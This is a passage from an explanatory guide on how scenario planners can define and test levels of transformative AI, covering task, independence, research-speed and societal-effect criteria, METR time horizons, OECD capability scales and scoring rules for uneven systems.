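The Threshold descriptions cover how independently AI works as well as the tasks it does: AI follows directions at the first level, needs oversight at the second and can replace a worker at the third. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a stricter standard of independence. One of his descriptions of transformative AI, reproduced in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, covers systems that can fulfil "all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans" in developing another technology.

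However, "unaided" is ambiguous. A system that prepares a firm's accounts might notice that they are due and start without a request, work for a week without help once asked, or file them without anyone's signature. Filing without a signature depends on permission as much as ability, since the law may require one however good the accounts are. Forecasters who want to keep capability separate from adoption should therefore ask what the system could do if people let it.

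The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differ more in how much work AI does unattended than in how much it does overall. The share of all work that AI does without a worker, found by multiplying the fourth and fifth columns of the table, is 2% in the modest scenario, 9% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. Total AI use is 7.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while unattended use is 13.5 times as high. Unattended use is what displaces people directly, so it is the more useful figure for a ministry.

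Participants at Threshold 2030 also thought independence was worth tracking. One of the five forecasting questions they considered most critical was what percentage of workers AI would eventually replace by doing their jobs from end to end. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) posed a version of this question on an open forecasting platform. The median of the 22 responses was 14.1% for 2030, and the middle half ranged from 6.2% to 27.6%. That median is more than twice the conference's median for unemployment, but both can be right if most replaced workers find other jobs. The answer also depends on adoption as well as ability, because AI replaces a worker only when an employer decides to use it that way.

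Independence alone is a poor test of importance. A modern lift carries passengers all day without an attendant, but it isn't transformative AI. The test can also understate an advance. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* lists mixed teams of people and machines that outperform humans in many industries as one way AI might first matter greatly. If such teams doubled a country's output, a test that required AI to work unaided would still class the advance as substantial. So it makes sense to combine independence with a minimum range of tasks, as Threshold's third level does.

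### Faster AI research

AI developers watch AI's ability to do AI research especially closely. If AI systems could do this work, they might speed up the creation of their successors, and several years of progress might take months. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely such an acceleration is and what would follow, with a threefold acceleration as the main threshold.

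The definition uses effective compute, a measure of AI progress that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The increase in effective compute between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using only the older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

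With *E*(*t*) for effective compute at the start of year *t*, the threshold requires some two-year period before 2029 in which

*E*(*t* + 2) / *E*(*t*) ≥ *E*(2024) / *E*(2018)

Six years of growth must happen in two years. Because growth compounds, this requires much more than three times the usual yearly increase. Suppose effective compute had grown fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024, for a total factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold (4³) each year.

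It is hard to say when two very different models perform equally well. Earlier research often compared how accurately models predict text, but that measure misses improvements made after initial training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem. The survey instead defined equal performance by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other evidence. This definition is more relevant to planners, but no real panel exists to make the judgment.

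The median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among the eight experts in AI forecasting who took part and 8% among the ten superforecasters. Neither group thought the growth of physical computing power was likely to speed up much. They saw more room for acceleration in improvements made after initial training.

The survey then asked how hypothetical test results would change these probabilities. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider acceleration more likely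 than not, but some superforecasters would remain doubtful.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about how acceleration would affect society. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart.

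Participants' explanations suggest one reason. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, while the superforecasters were divided on this. The definition fixed a speed but not how capable AI would be at the end of the acceleration, so respondents supplied their own ideas. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR itself treats the medians as only suggestive. The confusion over what acceleration implies is still a useful warning, because a larger panel could easily repeat it.

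An acceleration criterion measures how fast AI capability grows, but whether AI transforms the economy depends on how far that capability gets. Progress at the 2018–2024 rate would never meet this criterion, even if it continued until machines could do all cognitive work. A threefold acceleration could also stop after two years, with systems that still need supervision, or the economy might be slow to absorb the new capabilities. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, automated research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. They regard this as a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

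For someone responsible for AI safety rules, the speed of progress may matter most, more than whether employers have adopted the systems. If progress ran at three times its usual pace, rules that took three years to agree would come into force after nine years' worth of progress.

### Effects on society

The best-known definition of transformative AI is based only on its consequences, not on what it can do. Karnofsky's short version from 2016 calls AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition" at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any kind of AI that has this effect qualifies, whether one general system or many narrow ones. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a later article by Muehlhauser from the same organisation, acknowledges that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. He suggests that talk of a "fourth industrial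 revolution" may be partly to blame. Business writers use that phrase for changes much smaller than the move from farms to factories.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the comparison with the industrial revolution is too vague, even for readers who take it literally. Karnofsky gave examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs or makes major contributions to science, but it is unclear what would make their effects comparable in scale. A rival definition based on economically useful work sets only a lower bound and leaves open what counts as useful.

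"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes three degrees of transformative change. Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change within one domain or sector. Transformative AI causes such change across most important aspects of life and society. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An AI system that permanently changed how doctors diagnose disease, and little else, would be narrowly transformative. It would not be transformative under Karnofsky's definition, which requires change comparable to those revolutions, so a health ministry and a finance ministry could misunderstand each other if they used the word in different senses. The three degrees help distinguish changes by breadth, but someone still has to judge when a change has become irreversible.

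Economists often prefer a numerical threshold. They usually define explosive growth as world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent rate. At that speed output doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. The threshold is easy to check afterwards, but it excludes some very disruptive futures. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, which doubles output in five years but is only half the explosive rate. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment in this scenario reaches nearly 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%. Korinek and colleagues call these effects transformative.

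Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, proposed a looser scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by how much they disrupt society. Inventions at each higher level are rarer and far more powerful, and the higher levels include technologies of the decade, the century and the millennium. Murphy and colleagues used the scale in a question to the Forecasting Research Institute's longitudinal panel. The experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the general public gave a 22% chance.

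The experts' answer is perhaps the nearest available estimate of the chance that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, since both refer to the Industrial Revolution. The two standards are not equivalent, because someone may rank the printing press well below the Industrial Revolution. The public also expected slower AI progress than the experts did on most other questions in the survey, so the ten-point gap between the groups may reflect lower expectations of AI rather than a stricter standard for a millennium's greatest inventions.

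A technology that spreads slowly will be slow to meet any criterion based on effects. An observer in 1785 who knew that James Watt had built an efficient steam engine, but judged it by Britain's output that year, would have missed its importance. Karnofsky's word "precipitates" allows for this, since AI can start a transition long before it is complete. But in that case, nobody could apply the definition with confidence until much later.

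The effects that count as transformative also have to include changes that economic statistics miss. Forethought's list of ways AI might first matter includes faster medical research and more reliable foresight, as well as economic growth. A government that could predict crises as well as meteorologists predict storms would work very differently, even if GDP kept growing at its usual rate.

### A hard case: AI systems in late 2026

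The AI systems of late 2026 show how far apart the four criteria can be. These systems can do much more than the ones Threshold's participants knew in 2024, but they are still far from able to do everything.

How well AI systems perform depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when software tasks are easy to check, AI can now complete ones about 20 times as long as the METR tasks it completes at the same 50% success rate. Its author had expected a factor of only about four. Someone who looked only at such tasks could conclude that AI has almost reached Threshold's second level in software.

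But an automatic check can miss much of what an employer wants. In a March 2026 research update listed in its *Notes*, METR examined AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Across the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues estimate that 14% of tasks were within AI's reach in mid-2026 and that AI was used about 10% of the times those tasks arose, which comes to 1.4% of all work. The estimate is deliberately conservative, since it counts tasks on which people barely use AI as zero, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach all cognitive labour. Judged by the tasks they can do, late-2026 systems are therefore a substantial advance rather than a transformative one.

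These systems come closer to the upper boundary in how independently they work. The high autonomy that the Government Office for Science describes already exceeds Threshold's first level, at which AI does not take the initiative. In the usage data that Korinek and colleagues draw on, people hand over the whole task in about half of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and in about three quarters of its use through other software. But people may still check the results, and they usually choose which tasks to do. These systems would therefore still fall below the boundary if "unaided" is read strictly, but they could fall above it if working alone for long periods is enough.

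The evidence on research speed is mixed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but the rate of progress also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. Redwood Research expects progress in 2026 to be "a decent amount faster" than in 2025, but does not claim that its pace will triple. The formal threshold compares a two-year period with the six years from 2018, so a burst of progress that began in 2026 might not meet it until 2028.

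Effects on society show most clearly that AI is not yet transformative, but they are the least useful guide to what comes next. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, even though its use has grown rapidly. They say this could mean either that the effects will remain modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme change. Their three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

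| Criterion | Boundary for a transformative advance | Verdict on late-2026 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Outperforms people at all cognitive labour | Substantial; far below the boundary across the economy, much closer in easily checked software work |
| Independence | Does whole jobs unaided | Substantial on a strict reading, disputed on a loose one |
| Faster AI research | Six years of growth in effective compute within two | Not shown; individual researchers are faster, but the rate of progress is a separate measure |
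| Effects on society | A transition like the industrial revolution | Not transformative so far; whether a transition has begun is unknown |

None of the four criteria clearly places late-2026 AI above the boundary. But a panel that used independence could argue at length about whether AI was already transformative. A panel that used economic effects would quickly agree that it was not, but wouldn't know how close it was to the boundary.

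### Capabilities or effects

The first three criteria describe what AI systems can do or how quickly they improve, and the last describes how they affect society. Much of the disagreement over "transformative" is about which of these a level should describe.

One argument for judging an advance by AI's capabilities is that they usually change before its economic effects do. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how large this lead could be. In that scenario, the share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve from 14% in mid-2026 to 50% at the start of 2030. By the start of 2028, the share is about 29%, so it has completed 43% of its rise. The effect on productivity has completed only about 16% of its rise by then, because it depends on that share multiplied by how often people use AI and by the gain from each use, and all three are still growing. A ministry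 that tracked capabilities would therefore see more of the change in advance, although the lead partly results from the model's assumptions.

Those who prefer to define levels by effects can reply that an early signal is useful only if it predicts the effects that matter. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI capabilities to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically different economic outcomes, partly because gains would spread unevenly and late. If they are right, a ministry that prepared for mass unemployment whenever AI crossed a capability boundary would prepare too soon. Tests can also exaggerate capability, as the rejected code changes show. Proponents of capability criteria can accept both points and still use those criteria if they treat crossing a boundary as a reason to look at adoption more closely, not as proof that the effects have begun.

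Capabilities also depend less on policy than effects do. Suppose a level counts as transformative only if unemployment passes 10%, and a government prevents this by retraining workers quickly. The exercise would record only a substantial advance, and the successful policy would look unnecessary, even though the technology and the threat were real. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's economists, told Axios that its scenarios "are not predetermined" and that people have some agency over which one arrives. That is a good reason to write scenarios about effects, but it makes effects an awkward way to define the level that a policy is supposed to respond to. Retraining workers does not make an AI system less capable, though governments can affect capabilities in other ways, such as by restricting chips or pausing training.

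The strongest argument for using effects is that planners have to deal with them. A finance ministry needs to know about tax revenue and benefit claims, and it can infer little about either from "outperforms humans on 95% of well-scoped tasks". *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* favours societal change as a milestone for scenario planning. It draws on a review of definitions by Matthijs Maas, who notes that a focus on impact puts less weight on the design of AI systems and on philosophical questions about them. For example, people can agree that a machine has changed how most people earn a living even if they disagree about whether it can understand anything.

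The usual way to estimate effects is a conditional forecast, which also shows disagreement about effects that a definition would hide. In the METR pilot, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences of even a tenfold acceleration. But a conditional forecast depends on the judgment of the people making it, and nobody has experience of an economy with transformative AI. When experts disagree that much, a planner may do better to specify the effect itself, such as 12% unemployment, and test a policy against it, whatever AI development might cause it.

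### Choosing a criterion by use

A designer can choose between the criteria by starting from the exercise's purpose. For the labour ministry, for example, the choice might go as follows.

1. Write down the decision or forecast that the levels will serve, and how long the response takes to prepare. An income-support scheme might need two years of legislation and software before it can pay anyone.

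2. If experts will forecast outcomes at each level, remove those outcomes from the definition. The ministry wants forecasts of employment, so it should define the boundary by tasks and independence: AI that can do nearly all the work of most office jobs, at a cost similar to a worker's, with nobody directing it. A safety regulator asking how much time it has to write rules could use research speed instead, but should also state how capable AI is at the end of the acceleration.

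3. If officials will only test a plan and nobody will forecast from the levels, describe the effect that would strain the plan. A pension fund might use labour's falling share of income and ignore research speed altogether. The capability behind the effect can go in a separate sentence, so that a reader who doubts one can still use the other.

4. If the boundary will trigger action, use capability to start preparations and effects to start spending. The ministry could begin building its payment system when AI passes the task boundary and make payments only when unemployment rises. This costs something if the rise never comes, but much less than paying benefits that nobody needs.

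5. Try the criterion on cases with a known answer and on one that is disputed. A lift should fail, the steam engine should pass by the date when planners would have needed to know, and the AI systems of late 2026 should get the same verdict from colleagues who apply the wording separately. If a misclassified case would change the decision, add a second criterion and state whether a future has to meet both or only one. Requiring both keeps out the lift but may miss the fusion designer, while accepting either does the reverse.

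## Describing each level so that experts read it alike

Once a designer has chosen a criterion, someone has to describe each level. Suppose the labour ministry describes its top level as "AI can do most office work by 2030". One expert may picture a laboratory prototype that succeeds half the time, while another may picture a product that firms already trust with their payrolls. They would forecast different unemployment rates even if they agreed about how AI affects jobs.

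### Date, capability and adoption

The date is the easiest ambiguity to remove. "By 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks leading AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length more than triples in a year, so experts who read the date differently are picturing different technology. The description should also specify whether a system must be on sale or can still be in a developer's laboratory.

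The writer then has to say whether the level is about capability or adoption. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which sets out Google DeepMind's classification of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They separate AI that has replaced a certain amount of labour from AI that is capable of replacing it. To describe capability, the ministry could write "could do most office work, whether or not employers use it".

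### Cost and reliability

"Can do" is vague until the writer says how often and at what price. METR's measure of task length shows how much depends on the success rate. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, and then, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, run each AI model about eight times on it. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

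P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Hobbs and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 217 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.65. The curve then implies that GPT-5 would complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and 37% of eight-hour tasks, and that its horizon at 90% success would be under eight minutes. Experts who assume different success rates could therefore truthfully describe this system as able to do a morning's work or less than eight minutes' work.

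Repeated attempts widen the range further. A system with an independent 20% chance of success on each try has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The extra attempts are valuable if a cheap test can pick out the good result, as in some programming, but an employer who has to read eight draft contracts may save nothing. The description should specify the number of attempts and include the cost of checking in the price. Karger and colleagues used a human standard for both, which is simple but leaves experts to decide which humans to use for comparison.

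### Which people and which tasks

Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of people fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, proposes a broader comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. If one adult in 20 can program, and an AI system programs better than half of those who can, it is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but at about the 97th of the whole sample. "Better than most people" would be true when the system is compared with the whole sample, but doubtful when it is compared only with skilled adults.

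An anchor also needs test conditions. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge measures search rather than memory if the system can search the internet. They recommend giving the people in the comparison the same tools as the system. For the ministry, "prepares a small firm's annual accounts from its receipts, using ordinary office software" is a better anchor than "strong reasoning", because two experts can picture the same finished product.

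The remaining choice is how to score mixed evidence, such as when a system keeps excellent accounts but negotiates poorly. This choice matters for the OECD's scenarios, for example, because they rest on separate scores for nine kinds of ability.

### How the OECD made its capability indicators

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta version. They consist of nine scales:

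- language;
- social interaction;
- problem solving;
- creativity;
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes knowing what one does not know;
- knowledge, learning and memory;
- vision;
- physical manipulation, which means handling objects;
- robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in a natural environment.

Each OECD scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to every aspect of the corresponding human ability (level 5). In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the OECD explains that it chose abilities over work tasks because there are thousands of tasks and most draw on several abilities. It also expects human abilities to stay fairly fixed, which would keep the scales usable as AI improves.

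A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. The work took five years and ended with a review by 25 researchers in late 2024. Some reviewers judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others examined single scales in their own fields. The technical report contains a draft indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

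The OECD rates current AI at the highest level where its performance is robust and reliable. It uses formal tests where they exist and otherwise competitions, studies of individual systems and expert judgement. The evidence is better for some scores than for others, because language and vision have decades of tests while social interaction and creativity have few. Some scales also compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the problems it still has to fix.

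The ratings describe the state of the art rather than any one system. A good language score may come from a chatbot and a robotics score from a warehouse machine. This is reasonable for a ministry whose employers can buy both, but it would mislead a reader who thought the nine scores described a single machine.

### From nine scales to four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues drew on research literature, trend analysis and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked each specialist what peak performance they expected by 2030, how much human involvement it would require and what evidence pointed either way. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios, and the team refined them in response. The specialists mostly expected something between slowed and continued progress, but all of them considered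 a wide range plausible. They informed and criticised the scenarios. The published account describes no independent scoring, so readers cannot calculate how closely the specialists agreed.

The table gives the scenario scores, which Hobbs and colleagues call hypothetical. The last column is one of eight variants they add for cases where some abilities advance faster than others.

| Domain | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Variant: Digital-Only AI |
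|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

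The scores under stalled progress are identical to the OECD's ratings of AI in late 2024. Slowed progress raises only four of the nine scores, by one point each. A roboticist who looked only at the scores for physical abilities could not tell stalled progress from slowed progress, although the written descriptions say that robots handle more complex tasks in warehouses and laboratories under slowed progress. Continued progress raises seven scores above their levels under slowed progress, and accelerated progress raises all nine above their levels under continued progress.

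Each scenario is also anchored to the lengths of tasks that AI can complete 50% of the time in seven kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues calculated these lengths by extending measured trends to mid-2030. Under stalled progress, task length doubles once more and stops. Under continued progress, it keeps doubling at its recent pace. Under slowed progress, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and under accelerated progress, each takes 10% less time.

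| Kind of work | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Web navigation | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Simulated robotics | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Computer use | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Autonomous driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

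The first three of these five kinds of work separate all four scenarios, but mathematics and science questions do not. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they assume that task length is no longer a useful guide to capability beyond that point.

The units are easy to misread. The software trend starts at 137 minutes, and eight doublings bring it to about 585 hours. That is 24 days of 24 hours each, but more than three months for someone working 40 hours a week. An expert who took "24 days" to mean working days would picture projects a third as long, and the scenario's own summary refers to professional tasks that take a person roughly a month. Stating task lengths in working hours would remove the problem.

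### A ladder or a profile

A ladder puts every system on one ordered scale, while a profile gives each system a separate score in each domain. Each of the OECD's four main scenarios is a profile, and together they form a ladder because Hobbs and colleagues assume that the different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The variants show what happens if those relative rates change.

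Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is a grid whose rows grade performance and whose two columns separate narrow systems, built for a defined set of tasks, from general ones. "Emerging" systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" systems the 90th. "Virtuoso" systems reach the 99th percentile and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

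A general system receives a rating if it reaches the required performance on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the models Emerging overall. They also asked developers to publish the mix of levels behind such a rating, which in effect adds a profile to the ladder.

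The grid is easy to communicate, but its percentiles are less exact than they look, because "most" has no agreed meaning without a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that clear classification needs a standard benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, likewise finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classing systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality. A system that handles law, accounting and programming but nothing else fits neither column well.

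Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a full profile, which shows what share of the human sample a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, planning and social understanding. They admit that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work. The OECD's scales are already more closely tied to practical work. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes how the OECD compares AI with the requirements of occupations in the same nine domains. The labour ministry could use that comparison to see which jobs' requirements a given profile meets, which it could not see from a single level.

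Profiles still hide uneven abilities within a domain. Leading systems retrieve facts extremely well but barely learn from experience, and the OECD covers both abilities with a single score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A profile therefore needs to list a few specific failures next to its scores.

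### One jagged system, several verdicts

An AI system in 2030 might complete month-long software projects but be unable to reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. A similar gap already exists. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The OECD's Digital-Only AI is close to the imagined 2030 system, so its scores can stand in for that system's scores here.

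A strict ladder requires a system to pass in every domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a rule, with a threshold for each family of abilities, and scores each family by the system's worst result on any set of tests. Applied to the OECD's scenarios, a strict rule places the jagged system at slowed progress because it falls short of the continued-progress scores in vision and both physical domains. A ladder that requires a pass in only most domains places it at continued progress because it matches that scenario's scores in six of the nine domains.

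A best-match rule asks which level is closest overall. One simple version adds up the differences between the system's scores *s* and a scenario's scores *c*, each multiplied by a weight *w* for the domain *d*:

distance = Σ *w*_*d* · |*s*_*d* − *c*_*d*|

With equal weights, the jagged system is 3 points from continued progress, 4 from slowed, 8 from stalled and 13 from accelerated, so it counts as continued progress by one point. If a ministry planning home care gives the two physical domains double weight, the distance from continued progress rises to 5 and slowed progress becomes the best match. If the labour ministry drops those two domains because it is concerned only with office work, the system is 1 point from continued progress and 4 from slowed, so continued progress is the best match.

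| Scoring rule | Verdict on the jagged system |
|---|---|
| Ladder, every domain must pass | Slowed progress |
| Ladder, most domains must pass | Continued progress |
| Best match, equal weights | Continued progress, narrowly |
| Best match, physical domains doubled | Slowed progress |
| Profile | No single level: 3 or 4 in seven domains, 2 in the physical ones |
| "Levels of AGI" | Set by its cognitive work alone |

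The kitchen does not affect the "Levels of AGI" verdict because Morris and colleagues do not require physical ability. If the system matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, they would call it Competent AGI. The same system would fall far short of the OECD's own AGI variant, which requires a 5 in all nine domains.

Adding the scores assumes that a step from 2 to 3 in vision equals a step from 3 to 4 in language. Nobody has shown this, so a one-point margin means little. The sums do show that two experts with the same evidence can choose different levels merely because they score it differently. A strict rule suits safety certification, where one weakness can be fatal. Best match is better for forecasting because it gives every future a level, but the level alone does not show how well it fits. An exercise that uses best match should fix the weights before anyone sees the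 evidence and ask each expert to name the domain that fits worst.

### How anchors expire

An anchor expires when it can no longer separate the levels it was chosen to separate. This can happen to METR's time horizon even though tasks can always be made longer, because METR can estimate a horizon only if its suite contains enough tasks that leading models fail. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters using those measurements could not distinguish a level that began at 40 hours from one that began at 100.

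The estimates had become fragile earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that leading models in 2025 were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. One extra success in that range changes the success rate by seven percentage points, and a developer could train on similar problems without meaning to, because the topics are public. A commenter replied that the exponential trend does not depend on those few tasks, because it spans six years and appears in other data. The trend may be sound even if a single model's value is too uncertain to show that the model has crossed a boundary.

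Errors in the human times are another problem because they flatten the fitted curve. For a model that passes nearly every task in the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

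Ordinary benchmarks go out of date because designers usually pick problems that are only slightly too hard for current models. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, was published in 2022 as a set of reasoning tasks, such as logic puzzles and multi-step arithmetic, on which language models had done badly in earlier evaluations. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems had reached its performance ceiling by 2025, so a level defined in 2022 as "reaches the top of BIG-Bench Hard by 2030" would have been reached at least four years early. Scores can also rise quickly on much harder tests. AI systems solved 2% of the university-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

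Progress can also overtake an anchor before the exercise is published. The OECD's stalled scenario limits AI to four hours of software work in mid-2030. The paper appeared in February 2026, when METR's estimate for the leading model was already about 12 hours. Even reducing that estimate by 60% would leave it above four hours. On this anchor alone, AI had already passed the lowest level, although the level's limits on robots and continual learning could still hold.

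### Anchors that last longer

An open-ended scale has no top score. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI systems' answers, uses such a scale, because a better system can always win more comparisons. But it measures preference. Hobbs and colleagues report that users did not prefer GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o, though GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition and GPT-4o scored 42%. Some users liked the older model's warmer tone. Such a scale can rank systems indefinitely without showing when one can do a clerk's job.

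Giving each level several anchors protects it against the loss of any one. If each of three anchors has an independent 30% chance of failing before 2030, there is a 78% chance that at least two survive and a less than 3% chance that all three fail. The chances are independent only if the anchors differ in kind. The OECD's seven task lengths all use the same unit and the same one-month limit, and six of them have hit that limit under accelerated progress. A software task length, a blind comparison of office work and a count of errors in live use would be less likely to fail together. They may give conflicting results, though, so the writer has to say how many must be met.

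Comparison with human work is closest to what the ministry wants to know. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test on digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the leading AI system's output as good as or better than a person's 47.6% of the time, which they read as near parity. However, that figure includes ties, and graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of cases. If ties were common, graders could have preferred the human's work far more often than the AI's. The tasks were also precisely specified, unlike much of what managers do.

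This kind of anchor lasts longer than a benchmark score because evaluators can draw new tasks from real jobs each year. It is slower and more expensive, since someone has to pay professionals to do the work and others to grade it. The standard can also rise over time. Human abilities may be stable, as the OECD assumes, but an accountant in 2030 will probably use AI and will be harder to beat than one in 2025. The writer should specify which tools the human may use, or keep a set of finished work from the starting year for comparison.

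### A level written out

With these choices made, the ministry's top level might read as follows:

> On 31 December 2030, businesses can buy an AI system that could do most office work, whether or not they use it. Given only a brief and one attempt at each project, it completes at least 80% of a sample of office projects that would each take an experienced worker 160 working hours. It costs no more than that worker, including checking. Professionals who do not know who did the work judge it at least as good as work done without AI in 2026. Physical tasks do not count. If the evidence is mixed, choose the level that fits the largest share of office employment, and name the kind of work that fits worst.

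The sample should be new and kept secret until the evaluation, so that developers cannot train on it. The 80% figure is a judgement, and a ministry that expects employers to replace staff only at 95% should use 95% instead. The ministry will still need a procedure for replacing outdated anchors, but in this case it could draw new projects without changing what the level means. A ministry planning home care would have to rewrite the sentence on physical tasks and take its sample from kitchens and bathrooms.

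## Testing proposed levels with an expert panel

The labour ministry's drafters know what they meant by each level, so they cannot easily judge whether others will read it the same way. In a panel test, people who did not write the levels use them to classify AI systems, and the ministry checks whether they put the same systems at the same level. It is better to find a confusing phrase at this stage than after a survey has gone out, when critics may find it first, as they did with the slow, moderate and rapid levels.

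To test the proposed levels, the organiser chooses a panel with varied expertise, asks each member to explain every level in their own words, and has the members independently sort short descriptions of AI systems into the levels. The organiser then measures how much they agree, lets them discuss the descriptions they placed differently, and has them sort again.

### Choosing the panel and checking what it understood

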